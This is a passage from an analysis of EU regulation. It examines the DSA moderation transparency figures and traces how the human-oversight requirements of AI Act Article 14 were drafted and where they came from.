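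The early transparency reports were hard to compare because platforms used different formats and categories. The European Commission therefore introduced a common template. The first reports to use it, covering July to December 2025, were due in late February 2026. According to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), the template lets readers compare platforms and check the reports against the Commission's separate database of individual moderation decisions.

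TikTok removed about 112 million items in that period, including comments, which it had not counted before. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of the violating content without prior human review, and TikTok later confirmed 97.6% of the automated decisions as accurate. The trade news site Social Media Today gives the same percentages. If both percentages applied to all 112 million removals, automated systems would have removed about 105 million items in six months, about 2.5 million of them by mistake.

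The template asks for three measures of how well automated systems perform. Precision is the share of the items flagged by the software that really broke the rules, so low precision means many wrongful removals. Recall is the share of all rule-breaking items that the software caught. Accuracy is the share of all its judgements that were right, including its judgements that a post was acceptable. Trujillo and colleagues collected the overall figures that each platform gave, three of which appear here as percentages:

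| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.27% | 99.96% |

YouTube's figures for user content can all be correct, although they look contradictory, if few videos break the rules. Suppose that users post a million videos and 10,000 of them break the rules. With a recall of 0.15%, the software catches 15 of the 10,000, and at YouTube's level of precision it also wrongly flags two or three acceptable videos. It still classifies about 99% of the million videos correctly, because most of them were acceptable and it left them alone. Facebook's figures show the same effect in a milder form, with accuracy that rounds to 100% although the software caught only about half of the violations.

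YouTube's filters are unlikely to miss almost everything, because YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative and attributed a large share of them to automation. The near-zero recall more likely results from how YouTube chose to calculate it.

TikTok's recall of 93.8% raises a similar doubt because it exactly matches the share of violating content that TikTok says its software handled without human review. TikTok may have taken all the violations it found by any method and calculated the share that the software dealt with. That calculation would omit any post that neither the software nor anyone else noticed, so the true recall could be much lower. If the three platforms calculated recall differently, ranking them by it would be a mistake.

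The shares of automated decisions are also hard to compare. In the Commission's database, TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated, which is close to the figure in its report, but YouTube's report shows far more automation than its database entries do. Facebook reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of its database entries as fully automated. One possible reason is that the platforms disagree about how much human involvement makes a decision only partly automated. Trujillo and colleagues ask for clearer definitions of these terms.

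The breakdown by language was also incomplete. Facebook gave figures for all 24 official EU languages, but TikTok and YouTube gave them by country, so readers cannot use a figure for Belgium to compare how well a filter works in Dutch and in French.

Staffing figures are the most direct information about the people involved, but they give little detail. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators without assigning them to languages or explaining what they do. Facebook and Instagram share moderators, all of whom Meta listed as proficient in English, although only 4% work exclusively in it. Some who work in languages such as Spanish and Portuguese also handle content from outside the EU. Adding up the numbers for each language would count many people several times. X, formerly Twitter, reported slightly more moderators proficient in English than moderators in total.

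TikTok had 5,807 moderators for the EU in December 2024, down from 6,354 in its previous report, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok's latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*. The article suggests that greater reliance on AI may explain the fall, which is plausible, but the number of moderators alone is not enough to confirm it. TikTok also claimed 99.1% accuracy for its automated moderation in the second half of 2024. The lower figures for late 2025 do not prove that its software got worse, because the 2024 figure predates the common template and may have measured something else.

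### How little the figures reveal about human judgement

The DSA requires platforms to publish error rates for their software but not for their moderators. The software's error rate may also depend on human judgement. If a platform checks a filter by asking moderators whether they agree with it, the result measures agreement rather than accuracy. Moderators who see the filter's decision first and tend to accept it will make the filter look accurate, and their own mistakes will go unrecorded. If the platform instead counts a removal as correct unless someone successfully appeals, wrongful removals that nobody appeals will lower the reported error rate.

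Meta's handling of a speech in Pakistan's parliament shows that it may be hard to establish whether a moderation decision is correct. In May 2023 a politician called for the hanging of public officials, himself included, and a news outlet posted the video on Facebook. Meta's automated systems flagged it 45 times as possible incitement to violence. Two human reviewers disagreed about whether it broke the rules. Specialists at Meta then decided that it did not, and Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews selected cases, agreed. A staffing report would count both reviewers but would not show that they disagreed.

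Staff numbers also don't show how long moderators spend on each post, how many posts they see in a day, or whether they can overrule the software without justifying it to a manager. A platform with six thousand moderators who spend a few seconds on each post may involve less human judgement than one with a thousand who spend several minutes.

Reversed decisions offer some evidence from outside the filter's own statistics. Platforms reversed almost 50 million moderation decisions in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). This figure shows that platforms correct decisions on a large scale, but not how many of the original decisions a person had made or how carefully staff examined the complaints. A high number of reversals could mean that the first decisions were poor, that complaint staff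 were thorough, or both.

Users can also take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform, whose decision does not bind either side. These bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving major platforms and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. People are more likely to pursue a dispute when they have a strong case, so the disputes are not a fair sample of all moderation decisions. The 52% therefore cannot be compared directly with the 97.6% of automated decisions that TikTok confirmed as accurate.

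In a fairer test, several qualified people would each judge the same random sample of posts, including posts nobody had flagged, without seeing the software's decisions or one another's. This would measure how often moderators disagree as well as how often the software is wrong. The DSA does not require platforms to run such a test or publish the results.

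## What Article 14 requires and how its text changed

Article 14 of the AI Act mainly concerns the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it, whereas the trading and platform rules apply to the firm that uses the software.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026 and marks passages that the Digital Omnibus on AI added or amended. It marks none in Article 14, so the rule that providers must meet from December 2027 is still the one that Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024.

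### The duty and its aim

Paragraph 1 requires the system to be designed, with suitable interface tools, so that "natural persons" (people, not companies) can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The Act does not define "effectively".

Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether the system is used as intended or misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. The paragraph emphasises risks that remain even though the system meets the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy, so a provider cannot sell an inaccurate system and leave the customer's staff to catch the errors.

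Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

Suppose a software company sells a bank a credit-scoring system that gives each loan applicant a score from 0 to 100 and recommends refusal below 50. The company might build in a screen that lists the facts that lowered a score. It might also specify that a loan officer should personally examine every application that scores between 45 and 55. The bank would have to supply the officers for that second measure, and the company can only describe it in the instructions for use, as Article 13 requires.

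### Five abilities, in a bank

Paragraph 4 requires the provider to deliver the system in a way that enables the people assigned to oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things.

First, they must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation. The bank's loan officers would need to know, for instance, that the software company trained the system mostly on salaried borrowers and that it is less reliable for self-employed people. They would also need to be able to see changes in the system's behavior over time, such as a jump in the refusal rate from 20% to 35% in a week, perhaps because a data supplier changed its format.

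Second, they must be able to remain aware of automation bias. The clause mentions in particular systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, such as the bank's. To comply, a provider could put a reminder on the screen or hide the recommendation until the officer has recorded a first opinion. Paragraph 4 requires only awareness, so the reminder might be enough.

Third, they must be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 40 could mean that the applicant has a 40% chance of repaying the loan or looks safer than 40% of past borrowers. If 95% of past borrowers repaid, the applicant is a terrible risk under the first meaning and an ordinary one under the second. An officer who confuses the two meanings will make bad decisions even if the system works perfectly.

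Fourth, they must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. If an applicant scored 42 because the system counted a debt that had already been repaid, an officer could still approve the application. Software that closed the file as soon as it recommended refusal, with no way to enter a different decision, would not meet this requirement.

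The fifth ability is to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state. If the bank stops its software, applications not yet scored could go to staff, and the software should not automatically refuse them.

None of this requires a person to approve every score. As far as Article 14 is concerned, the bank could let the system decide most applications alone while staff monitor the overall results and step in when needed. (The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, separately restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.)

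### Designing for oversight and overseeing well

Two banks could buy the same scoring system. At one, loan officers have ten minutes for each file and may overrule the score. At the other, they handle 200 files a day and have to justify every override to a manager. Oversight is probably much worse at the second bank, but the software company has complied equally well with Article 14 in both cases, because it supplied a product that people could oversee.

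The drafting history shows that the Council wanted this division. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) is a note that the French presidency, which then chaired the Council's meetings, sent to national delegations on 13 January 2022. It proposed changes to the Commission's draft, with brief reasons. The Commission's version of paragraph 4 required the oversight measures to "enable the individuals" in charge to do the five things. The presidency's version required the system to reach the user "in such a way" that those people could do them. According to the note, the changes to paragraph 4 were meant to clarify that the technical requirements fall on the provider.

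According to a footnote in the same note, the presidency had addressed some comments about the user's role in oversight in a new version of Article 29. That article became Article 26 of the final Act, which requires deployers to assign oversight to suitable people.

In its amendments of June 2023, which EUR-Lex prints beside the Commission's wording, Parliament adopted the Council's new opening to paragraph 4 almost word for word. But it also added a sentence to paragraph 1 requiring the people in charge of oversight to have sufficient AI literacy and "the necessary support and authority". This requirement concerns staff, and a provider that sells software to a bank does not control the bank's staff.

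Parliament also removed "can" from the Commission's requirement in paragraph 1 that systems be designed so that they "can be effectively overseen". Read literally, this would have required that systems actually be overseen effectively, not just that they could be. Parliament gave no reason in the amendments, so the omission may have been only a drafting choice. The final Act restored "can" and left the sentence about staff out of Article 14.

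Even a duty limited to design is hard to test. It is much harder for a provider to show that people oversee a system effectively than to show that an override button works, because effective oversight also depends on who those people are and how they work. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says it remains a challenge to define when oversight is effective, when overseers recognise automation bias, or when they understand a system's limits well enough, and that compliance tests will probably be complex. For example, a provider could put faulty recommendations into a trial and count how many the participants notice, but the result might not hold for a customer's busier or less experienced staff.

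### From the proposal to the final text

The Council of the European Union used the title of the French presidency's note again for its general approach, the negotiating position that ministers took up in December 2022. That document, Parliament's amendments, the Commission's proposal and the final Act make it possible to follow each clause:

| Clause | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
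|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the system | "fully understand" | "understand" | "be aware of and sufficiently understand" | "properly understand" |
| Limit on the five abilities | "as appropriate to the circumstances" | "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances" | Same as the Council | "as appropriate and proportionate" |
| Automation bias | Awareness, in particular for systems that inform or recommend | Awareness only | Same as the Commission, plus a separate duty on providers | Same as the Commission |
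| Stopping the system | "Stop" button or similar procedure | Same as the Commission | Adds a halt in a safe state, with an exception | Adds a halt in a safe state, without the exception |
| Checking a biometric match | Two people | Two people separately, with an exception for police and border work | Two people with competence, training and authority | Two such people separately, with the exception |

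The first deletion was the word "fully", which the French presidency removed in January 2022. In its note, the presidency wrote that the changes to paragraph 4 were also meant to keep the requirements from being "too excessive, depending on the circumstances". This is the only reason on record, and it covers the paragraph as a whole, but it plausibly explains the removal of "fully". Even the developers of a large machine-learning model cannot fully explain how it reaches its results, so a provider could hardly have enabled a loan officer to do so.

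Parliament proposed "sufficiently" and inserted "relevant" before "capacities and limitations". The final Act kept "relevant" but used "properly", which appears in neither position and so probably came out of the trilogues. None of the three positions explains the choice. "Sufficiently" and "properly" differ only slightly, and both set a lower standard than "fully". The bank's officers would have to know that the model does badly with self-employed applicants, but not how it weighs its hundreds of variables.

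The wording on speed also changed. The Commission's draft called for overseers to monitor the system so that they could detect and address anomalies "as soon as possible". The Council cut the reference to anomalies, and Parliament kept it. The final Act includes the reference but omits "as soon as possible". Article 14 therefore contains no time requirement, while RTS 6 requires a trading firm's software to raise an alert within five seconds.

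Proportionality entered the text in two places. The Council added the word "proportionate", which qualifies the five abilities. The requirement in paragraph 3 that measures match the risks, autonomy and context resembles an amendment by Parliament, which had wanted oversight to "take into account" similar factors. The Commission's draft was already flexible, since it required the five abilities only "as appropriate to the circumstances", but "proportionate" gives providers a further argument about cost. The company behind the scoring system might offer simpler controls in a version for €200 overdrafts than in one for mortgages. The text does not settle whether it could leave out one of the five abilities entirely.

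According to the cover note to its general approach, the Council adjusted many of the requirements for high-risk systems to make them more technically feasible and less burdensome. The note names Article 14 only in connection with additions that help providers and users cooperate.

The final Act contains the Commission's clause on automation bias, without the Council's cut or the further duty Parliament proposed. The Council's position kept the duty to enable awareness of the bias but removed the words about systems that provide information or recommendations. The Council did not explain this cut in its cover note. Parliament left the clause unchanged but proposed that Article 16 also require providers to ensure that overseers were "specifically made aware of the risk of automation or confirmation bias". Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

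The final text omits other parts of Parliament's position. Parliament wanted oversight to address risks to the environment as well, and systems to be designed to allow a thorough investigation after an incident. Its version also specifically mentioned decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect people, wording close to that of the General Data Protection Regulation.

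### When stopping is too slow or causes harm

A stop button works well for the bank's future applicants, but it doesn't correct decisions already made. Suppose the system decides 600 online applications an hour and a data fault makes it refuse everyone who moved house in the past year. If 10% of applicants have moved and staff notice the fault after five hours, the system has wrongly refused 300 people. The bank would have to find them in the system's logs and use the fourth ability, reversing an output, to correct each decision.

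An electricity network is a harder case. Annex III covers AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity. Imagine a system that responds to a sudden shortage by selecting, within a fraction of a second, which districts to cut off so that the rest of the network stays up. If it misreads a sensor, it may cut off a hospital's district before anyone in the control room has looked at the screen. But if the shortage is real and an operator who distrusts the system presses "stop", no district is cut off and the whole network may collapse.

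The final wording deals with the second problem better than the first. The system must be able to halt in a safe state. For this network, that might mean conventional relays take over and disconnect districts in a fixed order, because simply being "off" would not be safe. The provider must therefore consider what happens after the stop, which neither the Commission's draft nor the Council's position required. Article 14 also lets a person "intervene" in the system's operation instead of interrupting it, so an operator might lock one district's supply on while the system keeps managing the others.

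Parliament, which introduced the safe state, had also wanted an exception to the stop function where human interference "increases the risks or would negatively impact the performance" of the system, judged by the state of the art. An exception for increased risk would have suited the electricity network. The exception for performance was much wider, because the provider of almost any accurate system could argue that interference makes it perform worse, so the bank's software might not have needed a stop function either.

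The final Act does not contain the exception, and the published positions do not explain why. A provider that believes stopping its system is dangerous now has to design a safe way to stop it. The provider may still argue that a stop function is not "appropriate and proportionate" for its system, but it has to rely on that general wording because there is no express exemption.

In the case of the misread sensor, any stop function comes too late. An automatic limit would help, for example one that prevents the system from ever disconnecting a hospital's district. RTS 6 makes such limits compulsory for trading algorithms. Article 14 does not mention them, but according to recital 73, which explains the article, oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system is subject to "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" and responds to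 its human operator.

Recitals are not binding on their own, so a provider's firmer obligation to build such a limit comes from other articles. Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. Article 15 requires systems to be resilient against errors and faults, and suggests backup or fail-safe plans as one way to do this. Measures under these two articles have to control errors that happen faster than a person can react, and human oversight under Article 14 can only deal with the errors that remain.

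Recital 73 adds that high-risk systems should include, as appropriate, mechanisms that guide and inform the person in charge about whether, when and how to intervene. An operator who has a stop button but no such guidance has to guess what to do, as Knight Capital's staff did when they could not find the source of their orders. Article 14 has no equivalent of the policy that RTS 6 requires on when to use the kill functionality.

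### Two people to check a biometric match

Paragraph 5 contains the most specific rule in Article 14. It applies to remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, typically by comparing faces from a camera with a database. It does not apply to systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, such as passport gates. The deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

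In paragraph 5, the design duty comes closest to a rule about how people work. It still operates through the provider's measures, but these must ensure that the deployer takes no action without the two checks. For instance, the provider could program the system to alert officers on the street only after two people have logged in and confirmed the match.

The French presidency explained in its note that it added "separately" to make the provision effective. To see why the word matters, suppose that a system produces 100 wrong matches and that a trained person mistakenly confirms one in ten of them. One person checking would let ten wrong matches through. Adding a second person would reduce that to one if their mistakes are unrelated, but would leave it at ten if the second person sees the first person's answer and always agrees. In practice, the number would probably fall between one and ten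 even with careful checks, since two strangers who look alike may well fool both people.

Paragraph 5 does not forbid the second person from knowing what the first decided. Recital 73 permits a fairly light procedure in which both people may work for the same organisation and one may be the system's operator. Under the recital, the requirement should not cause unnecessary burdens or delays, and it could be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications automatically. Article 12 requires those logs to identify the people who took part. The logs would record that two people confirmed a match, but not whether the second had looked at the faces.

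The exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but it applies only where EU or national law considers the two-person requirement disproportionate.

The exception first appears in the Council's position and was in neither the Commission's proposal nor Parliament's amendments. The Council gives no specific reason for it, but its cover note says its policing changes in general are meant to ensure an "appropriate level of flexibility". Recital 73 refers only to the "specificities" of these areas. Police and border authorities are probably the main users of remote biometric identification, so national legislators could exempt much of the activity the rule was written for. The exception lifts only the requirement for two separate verifications, and the rest of Article 14 still applies.

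### The draft standard and official guidance

JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is writing the harmonised standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3 ("pr" marks a draft). DIN, Germany's standards body, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took public comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

The committee has reorganised this work more than once. It first planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together in prEN 18229-1, according to *prSRPS EN 18229:2025*, a listing by the Serbian standards body ISS. By March 2026 it had moved oversight to a third part, which also covered transparency, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The first part now covers only logging, according to the May 2026 draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the second covers only transparency, according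 to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Older articles and compliance guides that name prEN 18229-1 as the oversight standard are therefore out of date.

According to DIN, the draft standard contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for human oversight. Like Article 14, it is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Because it applies across sectors, covering products as different as credit-scoring systems and medical devices, it is unlikely to contain anything as precise as the five-second alert in RTS 6. It could still give providers agreed terms and methods for deciding what "effectively" and "properly" require of a particular product.

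The draft has no special legal force yet. A provider that follows the standard will be presumed to comply with Article 14 only after the committee has dealt with the comments, the members of CEN and CENELEC have approved the final version, and the Commission has published a reference to it in the Official Journal. The Commission announced the publication of such a reference for the quality management standard, EN 18286:2026, on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

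The way these bodies work has also drawn criticism. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The price of the text adds to the difficulty for outsiders, since DIN sells the draft standard for €105.20 or more, while anyone can read Article 14 free of charge.

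The Commission's guidelines are the other expected source of detail. Article 96 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which include Article 14. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification can help the software company work out whether its scoring system falls under Article 14, but they don't help it design the officers' screen.

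AESIA, Spain's supervisory agency for AI, has published a guideline of more than 30 pages on Article 14. Providers can use it while the standard is unfinished, but following it creates no presumption of compliance, and authorities in other member states can interpret the article differently.

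## Whether Article 14 drew on the trading and platform rules

Article 14 has several features in common with the trading and platform rules. RTS 6 requires a trading firm to be able to cancel its orders in an emergency, and an overseer under the AI Act must be able to stop a system. Platforms need qualified staff involved in their complaint decisions, and the two people who check a biometric match under Article 14 need competence, training and authority. These similarities could exist even if the drafters didn't draw on the older rules, because any legislator who wanted people to control fast software would probably ask for an off switch and trained staff.

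### Four grades of influence

Claims that one law influenced another can rest on very different evidence, which falls into four grades:

- Cited model: a drafting document names the earlier rule as the source of a requirement.
- Carried-over wording: the later law repeats a phrase too distinctive for coincidence.
- Common source: both laws took the idea from a third text.
- Resemblance: the two rules do similar things, and nothing more connects them.

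Medical device law provides an example of carried-over wording. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices describes risk management as a "continuous iterative process throughout the entire lifecycle of a device". Article 9 of the AI Act proposal called for a "continuous iterative process run throughout the entire lifecycle" of a high-risk system, and both texts then require "regular systematic updating". Two teams working independently would be very unlikely to use the same three phrases in the same order.

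The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) describes the autonomy of some AI systems with the words "limited or no human intervention", which also appear in MiFID II's definition of algorithmic trading. This shared wording does not connect RTS 6 to Article 14, because the words are ordinary English and the assessment uses them to explain why AI is risky, not to say what overseers should do.

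The order of events made influence possible, and the people involved also overlapped. The Commission's Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology prepared both the DSA and the AI Act. In Parliament, the internal market committee led on the DSA and shared the lead on the AI Act. RTS 6 came from ESMA and the Commission's financial services department, but Commission departments comment on one another's drafts before publication, so financial officials could also have suggested ideas.

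The drafters' opportunity to draw on the trading and platform rules is weak evidence that they did, because they could also have found examples of human oversight in many other texts. More than 1,200 people and organisations responded to the Commission's 2020 consultation on AI, and over 350 organisations had tested a checklist for trustworthy AI.

### What the Commission's impact assessment cites

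The AI Act proposal of April 2021 was accompanied by an impact assessment, a staff paper in which the Commission explained its choices. Human oversight is one of five requirements that the Commission had identified in a 2020 policy paper. According to the assessment, the Commission derived them from the ethics guidelines that its High-Level Expert Group on AI, a group of 52 outside experts, had published in 2019. The same passage describes the requirements as largely consistent with principles from the OECD, the Council of Europe and a US executive order, and does not mention MiFID II or the DSA.

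The assessment cites the trading rules at least three times for other purposes, so the officials certainly knew them. The first is in a survey of existing law, which states that specific rules apply to trading algorithms and cites RTS 6 in a footnote.

The second comes in the discussion of regulating AI sector by sector, a policy the Commission rejected. A footnote gives two existing examples, the EU's rules on drones and the MiFID II rules on trading algorithms. The Commission thought that more laws of this kind would define AI inconsistently, take a long time to write and leave authorities without a common way to cooperate, so it chose a single law for high-risk systems in all sectors. MiFID II therefore appears as an example of the approach the Commission decided against. The Commission objected to having many separate laws, and the assessment contains no criticism of the controls that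 RTS 6 requires.

The third citation explains why trading is not on the high-risk list. Parliament had asked the European Commission in October 2020 to treat trading as a high-risk use. The Commission replied in a footnote that it had left out algorithmic trading because RTS 6 already regulated it "extensively". One of its criteria for choosing high-risk uses was whether existing EU law could prevent or substantially reduce the risk. The trading rules thus had a documented influence on the AI Act's scope, but the record shows no sign that the Commission copied them into Article 14.

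The assessment treats the DSA in much the same way, as a law that would address the risks of automated tools on online platforms once adopted. It leaves AI used in elections and political campaigns off the high-risk list on the grounds that the DSA proposal and a planned privacy law were sufficient. (Legislators later added some election uses.) It also rejects a ban on manipulative microtargeting of voters and consumers, partly because the DSA proposal dealt with it. The same reasoning may explain why content moderation is missing from the list, although the footnote on high-risk uses does not mention moderation.

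The Commission did not mention RTS 6 when it discussed oversight, although it acknowledged precedents elsewhere in the same document. For systems that keep learning after their release, it noted that its approach was in line with a US Food and Drug Administration paper on medical software. For regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies test new products under supervision, it referred to a report by the EU's three financial supervisory authorities, including ESMA. Its willingness to cite precedents, including from financial regulators, makes it less likely, though not impossible, that it borrowed the oversight requirement from RTS 6 without saying so.

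### The other preparatory documents

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues also looked elsewhere for comparisons in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the Commission ordered for the assessment. They compared the approaches of Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan, Singapore, the UK and the US. Singapore's voluntary framework comes closest to the subject of Article 14, because companies that follow it decide how much human involvement an AI-assisted decision needs. Renda and colleagues also estimated the cost of each of the five requirements, with human oversight as a separate item.

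The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) repeats that the requirements derive from the expert group's guidelines. It mentions the DSA proposal as a law the AI Act must be consistent with. This means that the two laws should not contradict each other, and does not imply that one was modelled on the other.

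The later papers from the Council and Parliament don't change this conclusion. The French presidency's reasons for rewriting parts of Article 14 in January 2022 did not concern trading or platforms, and Parliament's 2023 amendments to the article do not refer to MiFID II or the DSA. Legislators did reconsider which uses should count as high-risk. In a compromise text, the Council of the EU (2021) rewrote the classification rules and added safety components of digital infrastructure to the high-risk list. But these changes affect which systems Article 14 covers, not what it requires.

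Parliament's 2020 resolution is a partial exception, because its draft law covered both trading and human oversight. It named trading as a high-risk use and called for people to be able to regain full control of AI, if necessary by altering or halting it. A halting requirement for trading algorithms would have overlapped with RTS 6. The Commission adopted the idea of halting but rejected listing trading as high-risk, so if the resolution influenced Article 14, it did so without introducing the trading rules.

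### The expert group's three modes of oversight

The 2019 guidelines describe three ways for people to oversee an AI system. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes, which is often neither possible nor desirable, according to the guidelines. With a human on the loop, people can intervene while the system is being designed and monitor it once it is running. With a human in command, people oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider effects on society, and decide when and how to use it.

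At a bank that uses credit-scoring software, a loan officer who signs off on each decision is in the loop. A manager who watches the refusal rate and investigates a sudden jump is on the loop. The directors are in command if they decide not to use the software for self-employed applicants because it judges them badly. The staff who monitor a trading algorithm under RTS 6 are mostly on the loop, but this shows only that the expert group's categories are broad enough to describe them.

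Article 14 does not name the three modes, but it uses some of the wording that explains them in the guidelines. According to the guidelines, being in command can include a decision "not to use an AI system in a particular situation" and the ability to override a system's decision. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to override its output. The guidelines also included a checklist. One of its questions was whether the organisation had taken safeguards against overreliance on the system, which resembles the later clause on automation bias. Another was whether there was a "stop button or procedure" to safely abort an operation.

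The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the policy paper that came between the guidelines and the proposal, turned these ideas into four possible forms of oversight:

- A person reviews the output before it takes effect, for example when an authority refuses social security benefits.
- A person can review it afterwards, for example when a bank's system has refused a credit card.
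- A person monitors the system while it runs and can deactivate it, for example with a stop button in a driverless car.
- The designers build in limits, for example by making a driverless car stop when visibility is too poor for its sensors.

All four forms of oversight appear at least partly in the AI Act. Review in advance appears as the double check of biometric matches, and later review as the ability to reverse an output. Monitoring and the stop button are both in paragraph 4 of Article 14. The last form appears in the recital on "in-built operational constraints". The European Commission illustrated that form with driverless cars, so the trading rules are not needed to explain the recital, even though its wording could suggest the automatic limits in RTS 6.

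The expert group's guidelines therefore reach the highest grade of influence on the core of Article 14, because the impact assessment names them as the source and their wording carries over into the article. Human oversight was also popular by then. According to the European Commission, 63% of respondents to the White Paper consultation rated it very important and another 22% rated it important.

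RTS 6 could still have influenced Article 14 indirectly. A member of the expert group may have known about the kill functionality in trading and suggested a stop button for that reason. The guidelines contain no evidence of this, and their passage on oversight does not mention trading.

### Data protection law and meaningful human involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which predates the AI Act, gives individuals the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where the person consents or the decision is necessary for a contract. In those two cases the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. For example, someone whose loan application an online lender has automatically refused could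 ask an employee to review it.

A lender might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal, so that the decision is no longer "solely" automated. In guidelines revised in February 2018, the EU's data protection regulators said that human involvement has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". It must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, and that person should consider all the relevant data. ESMA later took a similar view of traders who click to approve an algorithm's orders.

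The link between the GDPR and the AI Act is partly documented. The expert group cited Article 22 of the GDPR in the section of its guidelines on human agency and oversight. The impact assessment also relied on the GDPR when it explained what the AI Act did not need to cover. Parliament had wanted a right to redress among the requirements for high-risk AI. The European Commission left it out because it expected a separate liability law or existing law to cover redress. It gave the GDPR's right to challenge a fully automated decision as an example of existing law.

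This helps explain why Article 14 gives no rights to the person affected by a decision. Under the DSA, a user whose post is removed by a platform can complain and have qualified staff supervise the outcome. Article 14 gives an applicant rejected by a high-risk system no right to demand a review, so the applicant has to rely on the GDPR or some other law. If the drafters had modelled Article 14 on the DSA's complaint procedure, they would probably have included some way to complain.

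The 2018 guidelines may also have influenced the AI Act's wording on staff. They refer to authority and competence, and the AI Act requires "competence, training and authority" of the people who check biometric matches. But RTS 6 also requires skilled staff with enough authority to challenge the traders, so the wording doesn't show which source the legislators drew on, if either.

### The emergency stop on machines

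EU product safety law gave the AI Act its structure. According to the European Commission, the Act follows the New Legislative Framework, which the EU also uses for toys, medical devices and many other products. The framework leaves technical detail to standards, which helps explain why Article 14 has no five-second rule.

The choice also explains why Article 14 is addressed to providers. The European Commission saw a gap in existing laws on fundamental rights, which mostly bind the organisation that uses a system and often do not cover the company that made it. Unlike product law, the trading rules offered no model for closing that gap, because they also bind the user.

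Product law also requires emergency stops. Under the 2006 Machinery Directive, most machines need at least one emergency stop device that people can see and reach quickly. It must stop the dangerous process as fast as possible "without creating additional risks". Releasing the button must not restart the machine, and the device must back up other safeguards, not replace them. The condition about additional risks matters for a crane that lifts scrap metal with an electromagnet, because an emergency stop that simply cut the power would drop the load on anyone standing below.

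Article 14's stop function has more in common with this device than with the kill functionality that RTS 6 requires:

| | Machinery emergency stop | Article 14 stop function | Kill functionality in RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must provide it | The manufacturer | The provider | The trading firm that uses the algorithm |
| What it acts on | The dangerous process | The AI system | Orders not yet executed |
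| Required result | A fast stop that creates no additional risks | A halt in a safe state | Immediate cancellation of the orders |
| Partial use | Depends on the machine | A person may intervene without stopping the system | Any or all orders, on any or all venues |
| Express exceptions | Hand-held machines, and machines where a stop device would not reduce the risk | None, but "as appropriate and proportionate" | None |

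The most important difference is that kill functionality acts on orders, whereas the machinery rule and Article 14 both concern the machine or system itself and its condition after it stops.

The drafting history also suggests that Article 14 drew on machinery safety rather than the trading rules. In 2023 Parliament added the words "safe state", a standard term in safety engineering for a condition in which a machine can do no harm. Parliament also proposed an exception for cases in which human interference "increases the risks", which resembles the machinery exception for stop devices that would not reduce the risk. Neither change has an obvious counterpart in RTS 6.

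Article 14's wording goes back to the expert group's checklist and the White Paper's example of a driverless car. The group may have taken the stop button from machinery law, engineering practice or common sense, so the Machinery Directive has not been proven to be the source. But the Commission was certainly thinking about machines at the time, since it proposed a new machinery regulation on the same day as the AI Act.

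### The parallels graded

The last column of this table grades only the link to the trading and platform rules:

| Parallel | AI Act | Nearest trading or platform rule | Likelier source | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | "Stop" button and a safe halt | Kill functionality in RTS 6 | Expert group's checklist and the White Paper | Resemblance |
| Monitoring | Overseers can detect and address anomalies | Real-time monitoring under RTS 6 | Expert group's human on the loop and the White Paper | Resemblance |
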